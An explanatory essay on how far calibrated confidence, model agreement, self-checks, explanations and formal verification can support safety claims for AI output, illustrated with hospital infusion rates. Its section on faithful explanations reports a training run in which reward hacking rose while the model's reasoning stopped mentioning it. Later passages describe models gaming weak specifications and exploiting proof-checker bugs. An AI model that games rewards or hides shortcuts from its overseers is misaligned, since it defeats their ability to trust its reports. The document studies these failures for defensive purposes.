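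An engineer could instead apply the method to the errors alone. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot with a fallback controller that should take over when a planned action is likely to spill a bottle. The threshold is set using only actions that caused spills, so the guarantee is about the share of spill-causing actions that trigger the fallback. A hospital that wanted to flag 99% of wrong rates this way would need at least 99 examples of them. If its model were right for 99.9% of orders, the hospital would have to check about 99,000 orders to find that many.

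#### Why there is no guarantee for every input

A nurse would like 95% coverage for the particular order at hand, whatever its details. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof that no method can guarantee this and still be useful without further assumptions about the data.

Some exact inputs, such as a patient with a precisely measured weight, have zero probability of occurring twice. A second world could be identical to the real one except at one such input, x, where every possible answer is equally likely. The calibration data almost certainly contain no case at exactly x, so the method produces the same sets in both worlds. In the second world, a set at x that contains the right answer 95% of the time must on average include at least 95% of all possible answers. The method's sets at x must therefore be just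 as large in the real world. If rates could range from 0 to 1,000 mL/h, the average set at x would span at least 950 mL/h. A method that printed the whole range 95% of the time and nothing otherwise would do equally well.

Further assumptions help. If the answer is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise, the textbook prediction interval is valid at every input, but engineers would have to justify that assumption in the safety case. Without it, they can still aim for weaker guarantees. Duchi, a statistician at Stanford University, shows that split conformal methods come close to their target for most calibration sets, and that approximate guarantees are possible for chosen groups of inputs.

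#### High safety levels

Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023), in *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, tested whether conformal prediction could provide the strong guarantees that safety-critical uses require. They applied it to leading image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that it did not provide them.

The paper connects the result to top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right answer is among the model's k most probable ones. If each set consists of the model's top three answers or fewer, the sets cannot include the right answer more often than the model ranks it in the top three. If the model does so for 99.9% of images, coverage of 99.99% requires some sets with more than three answers. Newer, better models than those of 2023 need smaller sets for the same coverage, but the limit still applies.

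The amount of data is another limit. In the third step above, the position (n + 1)(1 − α) must not exceed n; otherwise, the set has to include every possible answer. For coverage of 99.999%, this requires at least 99,999 marked cases. With that minimum, the guarantee depends on the single worst score among them. An infusion pump also needs one rate, so the hospital can use a set of three possible rates only as a signal to ask somebody.

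### Uncertainty wrappers

Another approach from safety engineering estimates the error rate from the circumstances of each input, without needing the model's reported confidence. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, start from the view that nobody can prove or assume that an AI component will be right in every situation. They therefore place a separate component, the wrapper, around the model to attach a statistical estimate of uncertainty to each output. Their example is traffic sign recognition.

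The wrapper accounts for three sources of error: imperfect fit between the model and the task, poor input data, and inputs outside the system's intended scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that a decision tree divides inputs into groups by features that affect the error rate. For the hospital, these features might be the patient's age, the drug and whether the order is typed or handwritten. Engineers then count the errors in each group on representative data not used to build the tree, and compute an upper bound on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. The wrapper combines this bound with an estimate of whether the input is in scope.

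Suppose 2 of 400 handwritten orders for children and 20 of 4,000 typed orders for adults have wrong rates. The observed error rate is 0.5% in both groups, but the 95% upper bounds are about 1.6% and 0.7%. The wrapper reports these bounds, so a group with less data gets a more cautious estimate. This is an advantage over reported confidence, which may not change with the amount of evidence behind it.

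The groups still contain differences that the tree doesn't capture, and a patient just below an age limit may get a very different estimate from one just above it. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared wrappers with conformal prediction. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For prediction sets, a combination of the two adapted best to different inputs.

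A program can use the estimate to withhold outputs that are too uncertain. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) describes this as converting misclassifications into omissions. In the infusion system, an omission leaves a patient whose blood pressure is falling waiting for a pharmacist, and the safety case has to show that this wait is acceptable.

### When the argument succeeds

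*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, October 2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, gives the best current statement of the conditions under which calibrated confidence can support a safety claim. It divides a workflow into units and specifies for each whether AI may take part and what evidence would justify using its output. One option is a statistical gate, which accepts an output only if a score passes a calibrated threshold. The gate is intended for tasks where people can judge a sample of outputs against the specification but cannot judge every output in use.

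A valid gate must meet two targets at once, with a stated confidence. The error rate among admitted outputs must be low enough, and the gate must admit at least a minimum share of outputs. Without the second requirement, a gate could avoid errors by admitting almost nothing. The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- Engineers have declared the population of cases to which it applies, and those cases recur.
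- The model version is fixed.
- The reference labels are trustworthy.
- The calibration method is valid, and the data meet its assumptions.
- Somebody monitors the population for changes and recalibrates if it or the model changes materially.

Tan stresses that, even then, the guarantee applies to the population and does not establish that any individual output is correct. A one-off decision has no population, so Tan rules out a statistical gate for such decisions.

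Under these conditions, the argument relies on a measured error rate above a fixed confidence threshold instead of the premise that confidence is calibrated. The hospital must also state which orders the measurement represents. Suppose the hospital uses a model to sort typed orders into queues for its pharmacists, who check every order anyway, and a wrong queue wastes a few minutes. An error rate of 1% would then be tolerable. If the threshold admitted 80% of orders, the hospital would need about 374 marked orders to get the required 299 admitted cases, none of which could be wrong. The argument succeeds if the order forms are stable and the model version is fixed.

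Calibrated confidence doesn't support a safety claim for pump settings at one dangerous error in 100,000, because a confidence gate would need about 300,000 error-free cases and a new batch after each material change to the model. Claims about such low failure rates usually need evidence beyond testing. A statistical gate would also be the wrong tool for the multiplication, because an ordinary program can compute the rate for every order. A gate is better suited to reading handwritten doses, since only a person can say what the doctor wrote.

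Tan also asks when a gated system is at least as good as the process it replaces. If the process that handles rejected cases does as well on them as the old process would have done, then

gain in correct results ≥ share admitted × (old error rate on admitted cases − gate's error rate − specification gap)

The specification gap is the share of admitted outputs that satisfy the specification but not the real requirement. Suppose nurses who calculate rates by hand make errors on 2% of all orders, but on only 0.5% of the simple ones that the gate admits. If the gate has a proven error rate of at most 1% and the specification gap is 0.1%, the hospital cannot show that the new system is no worse than the nurses, even though 1% is half their overall error rate. The minimum improvement on admitted orders is 0.5 − 1 − 0.1, or −0.6 percentage points. With a gate error rate of at most 0.1%, the minimum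 improvement would be 0.3 points. If the gate admitted 60% of orders, the hospital could then expect at least 18 more correct rates in every 10,000 orders.

The condition about rejected cases may fail if seeing the rejected rate first influences the pharmacist. Tan's own case study, the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, used exact checks and human judgement but no statistical gate, so it does not test this part of the framework in practice.

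## Whether agreement, self-checks and explanations add independent evidence

A hospital that cannot collect 300,000 marked orders could instead ask a second model for the rate, run the same model several times, tell the model to check its own work, or ask it for an explanation. These steps help only if their results tend to contradict the rate when it is wrong. A second source that makes the same mistakes as the model will confirm most of them.

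### Independence of errors

Two sources make errors independently if learning that one is wrong about an order does not change the probability that the other is wrong about it. The probability that both are wrong is then the product of their error rates. Suppose two models each propose a dangerous rate for 0.3% of orders, and the pump starts only when they agree. If their errors are independent, both would propose a dangerous rate for 0.003 × 0.003 of orders, or 0.9 in 100,000, which just meets the hospital's target. This seems to save many tests, because about 1,000 error-free orders are enough to show that one model's error rate is below 0.3%.

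If the errors are correlated, the product is too low. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact probability:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the result from 0.9 to about 3.9 in 100,000, roughly four times the target. A correlation of 0.4 raises it to about 120 in 100,000. Two models that are both wrong might propose different rates, which the hospital would notice, but a shared cause such as a misread dose tends to produce the same wrong rate.

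Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, though they think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and detect signs of dependence. If the hospital doesn't assume independence, it has to test the two models as a pair, which again takes about 300,000 error-free orders.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers hoped to benefit from this multiplication long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs all of them on each input and chooses the output by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

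Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates.

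About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these two cases. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were most difficult.

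A second program still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than one. The experiment covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* is their later response to the method's supporters, in which they stressed that they had examined only one aspect of it, the independence of failures.

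### Shared errors among language models

AI models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. Developers also use several models to answer the same question or to judge one another's answers. The usefulness of both practices depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

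*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

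Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

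The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. This is less likely with an infusion rate, which leaves less room for interpretation.

If the hospital's two models were each wrong on 5% of orders, their errors had a correlation of 0.39, and they gave the same incorrect rate whenever both were wrong, agreement would have an evidential weight of about 2.3 and would raise the probability that a rate is correct from 95% to 97.8%. If their errors were independent, the weight would be at least 19 and the probability at least 99.7%.

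Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 open-ended mathematics problems, and all of them were wrong on 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, therefore cannot exceed 94.8% accuracy on this set. The true rate of shared failure is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure.

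Choosing models from different families may do little to stop both from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read judgements of true and false claims from the activations of 15 open models. With one kind of probe, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another kind, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% against 8.4%). This is possible under the formula because a partner with different errors may also make more errors.

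Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give each model two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, both have made an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the test cannot distinguish their answers from correct ones.

### Repeated samples and ensembles in RadSaFE-200

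Repeated answers from one model are even less independent, because they come from the same parameters and usually the same prompt. A model that has learned a wrong conversion factor may apply it in every run. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

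*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines both repeated samples and groups of models. Its test, RadSaFE-200, has 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked wrong options as high-risk if acting on them could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The researchers tested 34 models from seven families under six conditions. The last column of the table gives the share of all answers that were high-risk errors with a confidence of at least 80%.

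| Supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text from one search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search of the site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
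| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Confidence here means agreement between repeated samples, not a probability that the model stated. It is 100% if every sample chooses the same option and falls as the answers spread out. Without supplied evidence, it averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk wrong ones. The table suggests that a confidence threshold would not separate the two well. About two thirds of the high-risk errors (8.0 out of 12.0) had a confidence of at least 80%, so a gate set at that level would have let them through.

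Taking the majority answer from repeated samples barely changed the results. Across eight models answering without supplied evidence, it raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. The changes were also within one percentage point in the other two conditions.

Wind and colleagues then formed four ensembles, groups of three models that decide by majority vote. On average, an ensemble was less accurate than its best member and made more high-risk errors. All three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions without supplied evidence and on 6.5% with text from the single search. In an ensemble of three large models, the search raised accuracy from 85.5% to 87.0% but also raised unanimous errors from 7.0% to 9.0%. All three models read the same retrieved text, which may have led them to the same mistakes, although the increase was only four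 questions.

Many of the dangerous errors came from a small number of questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error, and on two of them every model was wrong. Knight and Leveson had similarly suggested that programs share faults because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

The clinician's explanation cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, far more than voting did. Clinicians wrote it knowing the right answer, so the result is an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, and a hospital should not expect the same from a search system. The remaining high-risk errors still had an average confidence of 85.4%, so agreement between samples remained a poor way to find them.

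### Asking a model to check its own work

A model that reviews its output may catch a slip, such as a dropped digit, because it may not repeat the slip. It is less likely to catch an error that comes from its training or from the patient's record. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models often did worse after reconsidering their answers without outside feedback, but could repair an error once somebody told them where it was.

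Theron tested error detection and repair separately in four small models solving mathematics problems. The models stated their confidence after each step, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, found the first error by comparing the steps with a reference solution. Average confidence at the first mistaken step was still between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence ranked a sound step above a mistaken one only 50% to 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

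Theron then changed the stated confidence at the faulty step and let the models continue. When the stated confidence was 10% instead of 95%, the models corrected themselves 4 to 23 percentage points more often. But inserting doubt after a correct step reduced the success rate by up to 23 points, because the models abandoned valid reasoning.

The hospital would face the same trade-off if it told its model to doubt every rate. Suppose the model is wrong on 500 of 10,000 orders. If the instruction led it to fix 20% of the wrong rates and spoil 5% of the correct ones, it would fix 100 rates and spoil 475. Current reasoning models may do better than Theron's four, because their training encourages them to recheck their steps. The hospital would still have to measure how many wrong rates the review catches and how many correct ones it changes.

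### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. Suppose the infusion model proposes 13.1 mL/h because the previous order in the patient's record had that rate, and then writes out the formula with the right numbers. The rate is correct, and the explanation is plausible but not faithful. If the pharmacy later sends a bag with a different concentration, the model may copy the old rate and write equally tidy working for it.

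A faithful explanation does not guarantee a correct answer either, because the method it describes may be bad. It does let a reader see what the model relied on and find any mistake.

Evidence from Google suggests that a model's written reasoning can omit what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's main figures. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased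 by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. The percentages may not carry over to released models, but we can use them to estimate how strongly an explanation that mentions no shortcut would count as evidence that the model took none. If a model that takes no shortcut never mentions one, the evidential weight of such an explanation falls from about 9 (1 ÷ 0.112) at the start of the training run to about 2.7 (1 ÷ 0.364) at the end.

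An explanation can still be useful if it contains something to check. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that in some applications it does not matter how a model produced a decision and its explanation, as long as they pass an independent check. If the infusion model lists the dose, weight and concentration it used, a program can compare them with the order, the record and the label, and then recalculate the rate. This works even if the explanation does not reflect how the model reached the rate, because the program does not rely on that part.

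### What makes a second source more independent

Different programmers or companies can still make the same errors. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for causes that could make several parts fail together and change the design to remove those causes, rather than relying on chance to keep failures separate. The hospital can do the same by asking what would make both of its sources wrong about the same order.

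Two models can make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. Models that read the same record will both take a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms and propose 28.9 mL/h. A nurse who weighs the patient has different information and can discover the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar weakness in self-driving cars, where a safety system that uses the main system's model of the road cannot react to a pedestrian missing from that model. They suggest giving the safety system its own sensors, or at least different perception software.

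A different method helps with other errors. A conventional program could work backwards from a proposed rate of 131 mL/h to the dose it would deliver, which is 131 × 1,600 ÷ (70 × 60), or about 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, ten times the ordered dose. This calculation would miss the mistake about pounds, because working backwards from 28.9 mL/h with a weight of 154 gives the ordered dose of 5. The hospital therefore needs different information as well as a different method.

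The most independent checks are physical measurements, which can be wrong, but not because a language model misread an order. Staff can weigh the patient and have a laboratory test the bag's contents. To check the pump, a technician can measure the fluid it delivers in ten minutes, which should be about 2.2 mL at 13.1 mL/h.

People lose some of their independence if they see the model's answer first. A nurse who calculates the rate before seeing the model's can still make mistakes, but the model's rate won't have influenced the calculation. The hospital also needs a safe response when the two rates differ. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when two programs gave different results. A hospital could hold the pump and call a pharmacist, who should work from the order, the patient's measured weight and the bag before seeing either rate.

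## How an output can be verified, and what verification leaves open

A pharmacist can check an infusion rate displayed on a screen by recalculating it from the order. If the two numbers match and the pharmacist's calculation is right, the displayed rate is right too, however it was produced. A checker automates this process. It takes an input and the corresponding output, and decides whether the output satisfies the specification.

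A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification:

checker accepts (input, output) ⇒ output satisfies the specification for that input

This condition does not involve the model. Tan notes that a deterministic checker can decide whether to accept an output regardless of how it was produced. The decision is only as strong as the checker's soundness, which engineers support with a proof or, if they have none, with other evidence. If the hospital's model were right for only half of all orders, a sound checker would reject many more rates, but every rate it accepted would still be correct. Because a sound checker accepts no wrong outputs, there is no upper limit on how strongly its acceptance supports an output's correctness.

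A sound checker may still reject correct outputs, so engineers also have to measure how many it turns away.

### Outputs that a program can check

Bloomfield and Rushby describe several kinds of AI output that suit this approach. One is a design in a broad sense, such as a plan, schedule, piece of software or physical part. Engineers often already have an analysis tool or simulator for the field. If they built and assured that tool by conventional methods, they can accept a design that passes its checks.

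A decision with a counterfactual explanation can also be checked. Suppose a model declines a loan, with the explanation that it would have approved the application if the income had been $5,000 higher. A program can compare that explanation with the lender's policy and reject the decision if the two conflict. Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution because such explanations can be manipulated.

A model could also output something like a machine-readable proof, with its answer as the conclusion and its explanation as the premises. The checker would have to confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises and that the premises are true. People often can't do this. A patient, for example, is unlikely to be able to verify an "AI doctor's" explanation of its advice. Logic software is good at testing whether a conclusion follows, but it needs a source of facts to test the premises. Bloomfield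 and Rushby suggest Wikipedia or a specialised reference, and they think the arrangement would provide only limited assurance.

The approach fails if no tool can analyse the output. An aerodynamic simulator might be unable to analyse an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ. For strategies in games or real conflicts, there may be no reliable method of analysis, and the only automatic check before anyone acts on them may be a second AI system.

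### Certifying algorithms

Some programs make checking easier by returning evidence with the answer. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call this evidence a witness, and they call a program that returns one a certifying algorithm. Their introductory example is a program that decides whether a graph can be two-coloured. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A two-colouring gives each point one of two colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour.

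Suppose a patient needs five drugs, A to E, through two infusion tubes, and some pairs of drugs react if they mix. If we draw each drug as a point and an edge between every pair that reacts, a two-colouring is a safe way to divide the drugs between the tubes.

If the reacting pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, the program outputs "yes" and a division, with A, C and E in tube 1 and B and D in tube 2. The checker confirms that the drugs in each pair are in different tubes. If E and A also react, the program outputs "no" and the cycle A–B–C–D–E–A. The checker confirms that every edge of the cycle is on the list, that the cycle ends where it began, and that its number of edges, five, is odd. An odd cycle rules out a safe division. If A goes in tube 1, B has to go in tube 2, C in tube 1, D in tube 2 and E in tube 1, where it would react with A.

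To find these witnesses, the program colours one point, gives its neighbours the other colour, and continues until every point has a colour, recording which neighbour each point got its colour from. If some edge has the same colour at both ends, the program follows the records back from each end to the starting point. The two paths and the edge together form an odd cycle. The user only has to understand why the witness proves the answer, not how the program found it, or even that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle.

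*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) sets out two things to prove before relying on such a checker. The first is the witness property, which means that a valid witness implies a correct answer. The argument about the tubes proves this for "no" answers. The second is that the checker program correctly tests whether a witness is valid. McConnell and colleagues point out that a checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks, so a formal proof may be feasible for the checker even if it isn't for the program. The checker can also run on every input in real use, whereas an ordinary test needs an input whose answer engineers already know. If the checker rejects a result, either the answer or the witness is wrong, and the user discards the result either way.

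McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for some questions only one of the answers has a known witness that is easy to check. *GraphTrials* (2024) gives the example of whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip along its edges that visits every point exactly once. A program that answers "yes" can return the route, but nobody knows of an easily checked witness for "no".

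### Proof assistants

For a mathematical claim, the witness can be a complete formal proof. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI models write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Lean, the proof assistant used in the examples below, has a small program called the kernel that checks each step against fixed axioms and rules. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, users don't have to trust the automation that helps them construct proofs, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. The same applies when a language model writes the proof.

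A model can also use a rejection to revise its output. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a loop in which a model proposes a formal text and a verification tool analyses it. If the tool rejects the text, the model receives the error report or counterexample and tries again until the tool accepts. If the tool is sound, the number of failed attempts does not affect the final result.

When a check is imperfect, repeated attempts raise the chance that a wrong output will pass. Suppose a check passes 1% of wrong outputs, and a model submits 50 different wrong ones. If the check's mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An engineer who measures a check on single outputs may therefore overestimate how well it will work in a revision loop.

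Formal proofs can contain steps that look absurd to a mathematician. In November 2026, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, in 175,187 machine-written files. A critic, Nielsen, found that the proof used a condition meant to express a geometric fact but defined it simply as "true", and concluded that the files did not contain a proof.

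In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) compiled all the files, which took 52 hours, and confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. An empty step contributes nothing to a proof, but the other steps may be enough without it. Schiller illustrates this with a short valid proof of 5 = 2 + 3 that includes an irrelevant fact.

Schiller asks three separate questions about such a proof: whether the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Strange intermediate steps alone are not a reason to doubt the proof on any of these points. Alpöge's files prove a statement from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Schiller cites reports that independent checkers have verified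 it.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another in the collection and each can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same are an example. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem known as the classification lists all the simple ones. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

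In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the Enormous Theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy.

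The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, avoided the problem by taking a different route.

Specialists had relied on this literature for decades, and they could judge it far better than a nurse glancing at a fluent answer can judge an infusion rate. They still missed errors, probably because readers tend to skip steps that look routine. A formal proof has to include every step, so the kernel rejects a proof with a gap. But an error in an argument does not make its conclusion false. A hospital that found a mistake in a model's working would have a reason to recalculate the rate, but the original rate might still be right.

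### Trust in the kernel and the software around it

Even a complete formal proof leaves some things to trust. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) lists them for its own Lean proof. Readers have to trust Lean's kernel, the formal statement of the main theorem with its four short definitions, and the axioms, which include two results that the proof cites instead of proving. They also have to trust Lean's compiler and interpreter, because 25 programs carry out large computations outside the kernel. They do not have to trust the project's Python programs or how the Lean code was written.

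The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions, so it could accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

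The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. The two checkers had unrelated bugs, but the proof exploited both. Lean's kernel never inspected one of the proof's expressions, and the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted that same expression. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

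A model that searches for any proof two checkers will accept tests them harder than Knight and Leveson's random inputs would. If the checkers' bugs are unrelated, few random proofs will trigger both, but the model may find one that does. De Moura still recommends independent checkers, since the false proof needed two separate bugs to pass, but says users must keep both up to date.

Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The fault was in a function that extracts parts of text strings, not in the kernel's rules. A check mark on the screen is therefore weaker evidence than a separate check of the exported proof.

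### AI-written code with a proof

An AI model can also write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new Lean kernel, con-leche. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a falsehood. Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

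The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but the compiler that turns it into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura thinks the Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's. Users who run both versions are much better protected, because a bug in one compiler is unlikely to make both versions fail.

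The theorem would also hold for a kernel that rejected every proof, so the evidence that con-leche is useful comes from running it. It checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

### The specification gap

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may require less than the engineer wanted. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a sorting program and specifies only that "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A model could write that program and prove it correct, and any sound proof-checking kernel would accept the proof.

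The engineer can close this gap by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For a list of numbers, the two conditions leave only one possible output. For patient records sorted by age, two patients who are both 70 could still appear in either order, which might matter if the ward works down the list. Without the added condition, if developers reward a model only for getting programs accepted, training may favour the empty-list program because it is easy to prove correct.

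Mathematicians have the same difficulty with formal statements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a small mistake. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. The Lean version allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody can prove it because it is false. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because a model can prove the weaker statement and appear to have succeeded.

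In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a narrower corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the check covered the main result.

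A statement may also be too long for people to check. Axiom's formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blogger has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family, and considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because if a definition left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem weaker, and it could still be proved.

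*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026), which builds on a Lean library for the classification, warns of the "semantic debt" that results when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. The library keeps compiling while its users lose track of what it establishes.

A translation can also preserve a theorem but change the argument for it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. If the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it gives no assurance about the written proof, which is the one people will read and may reuse.

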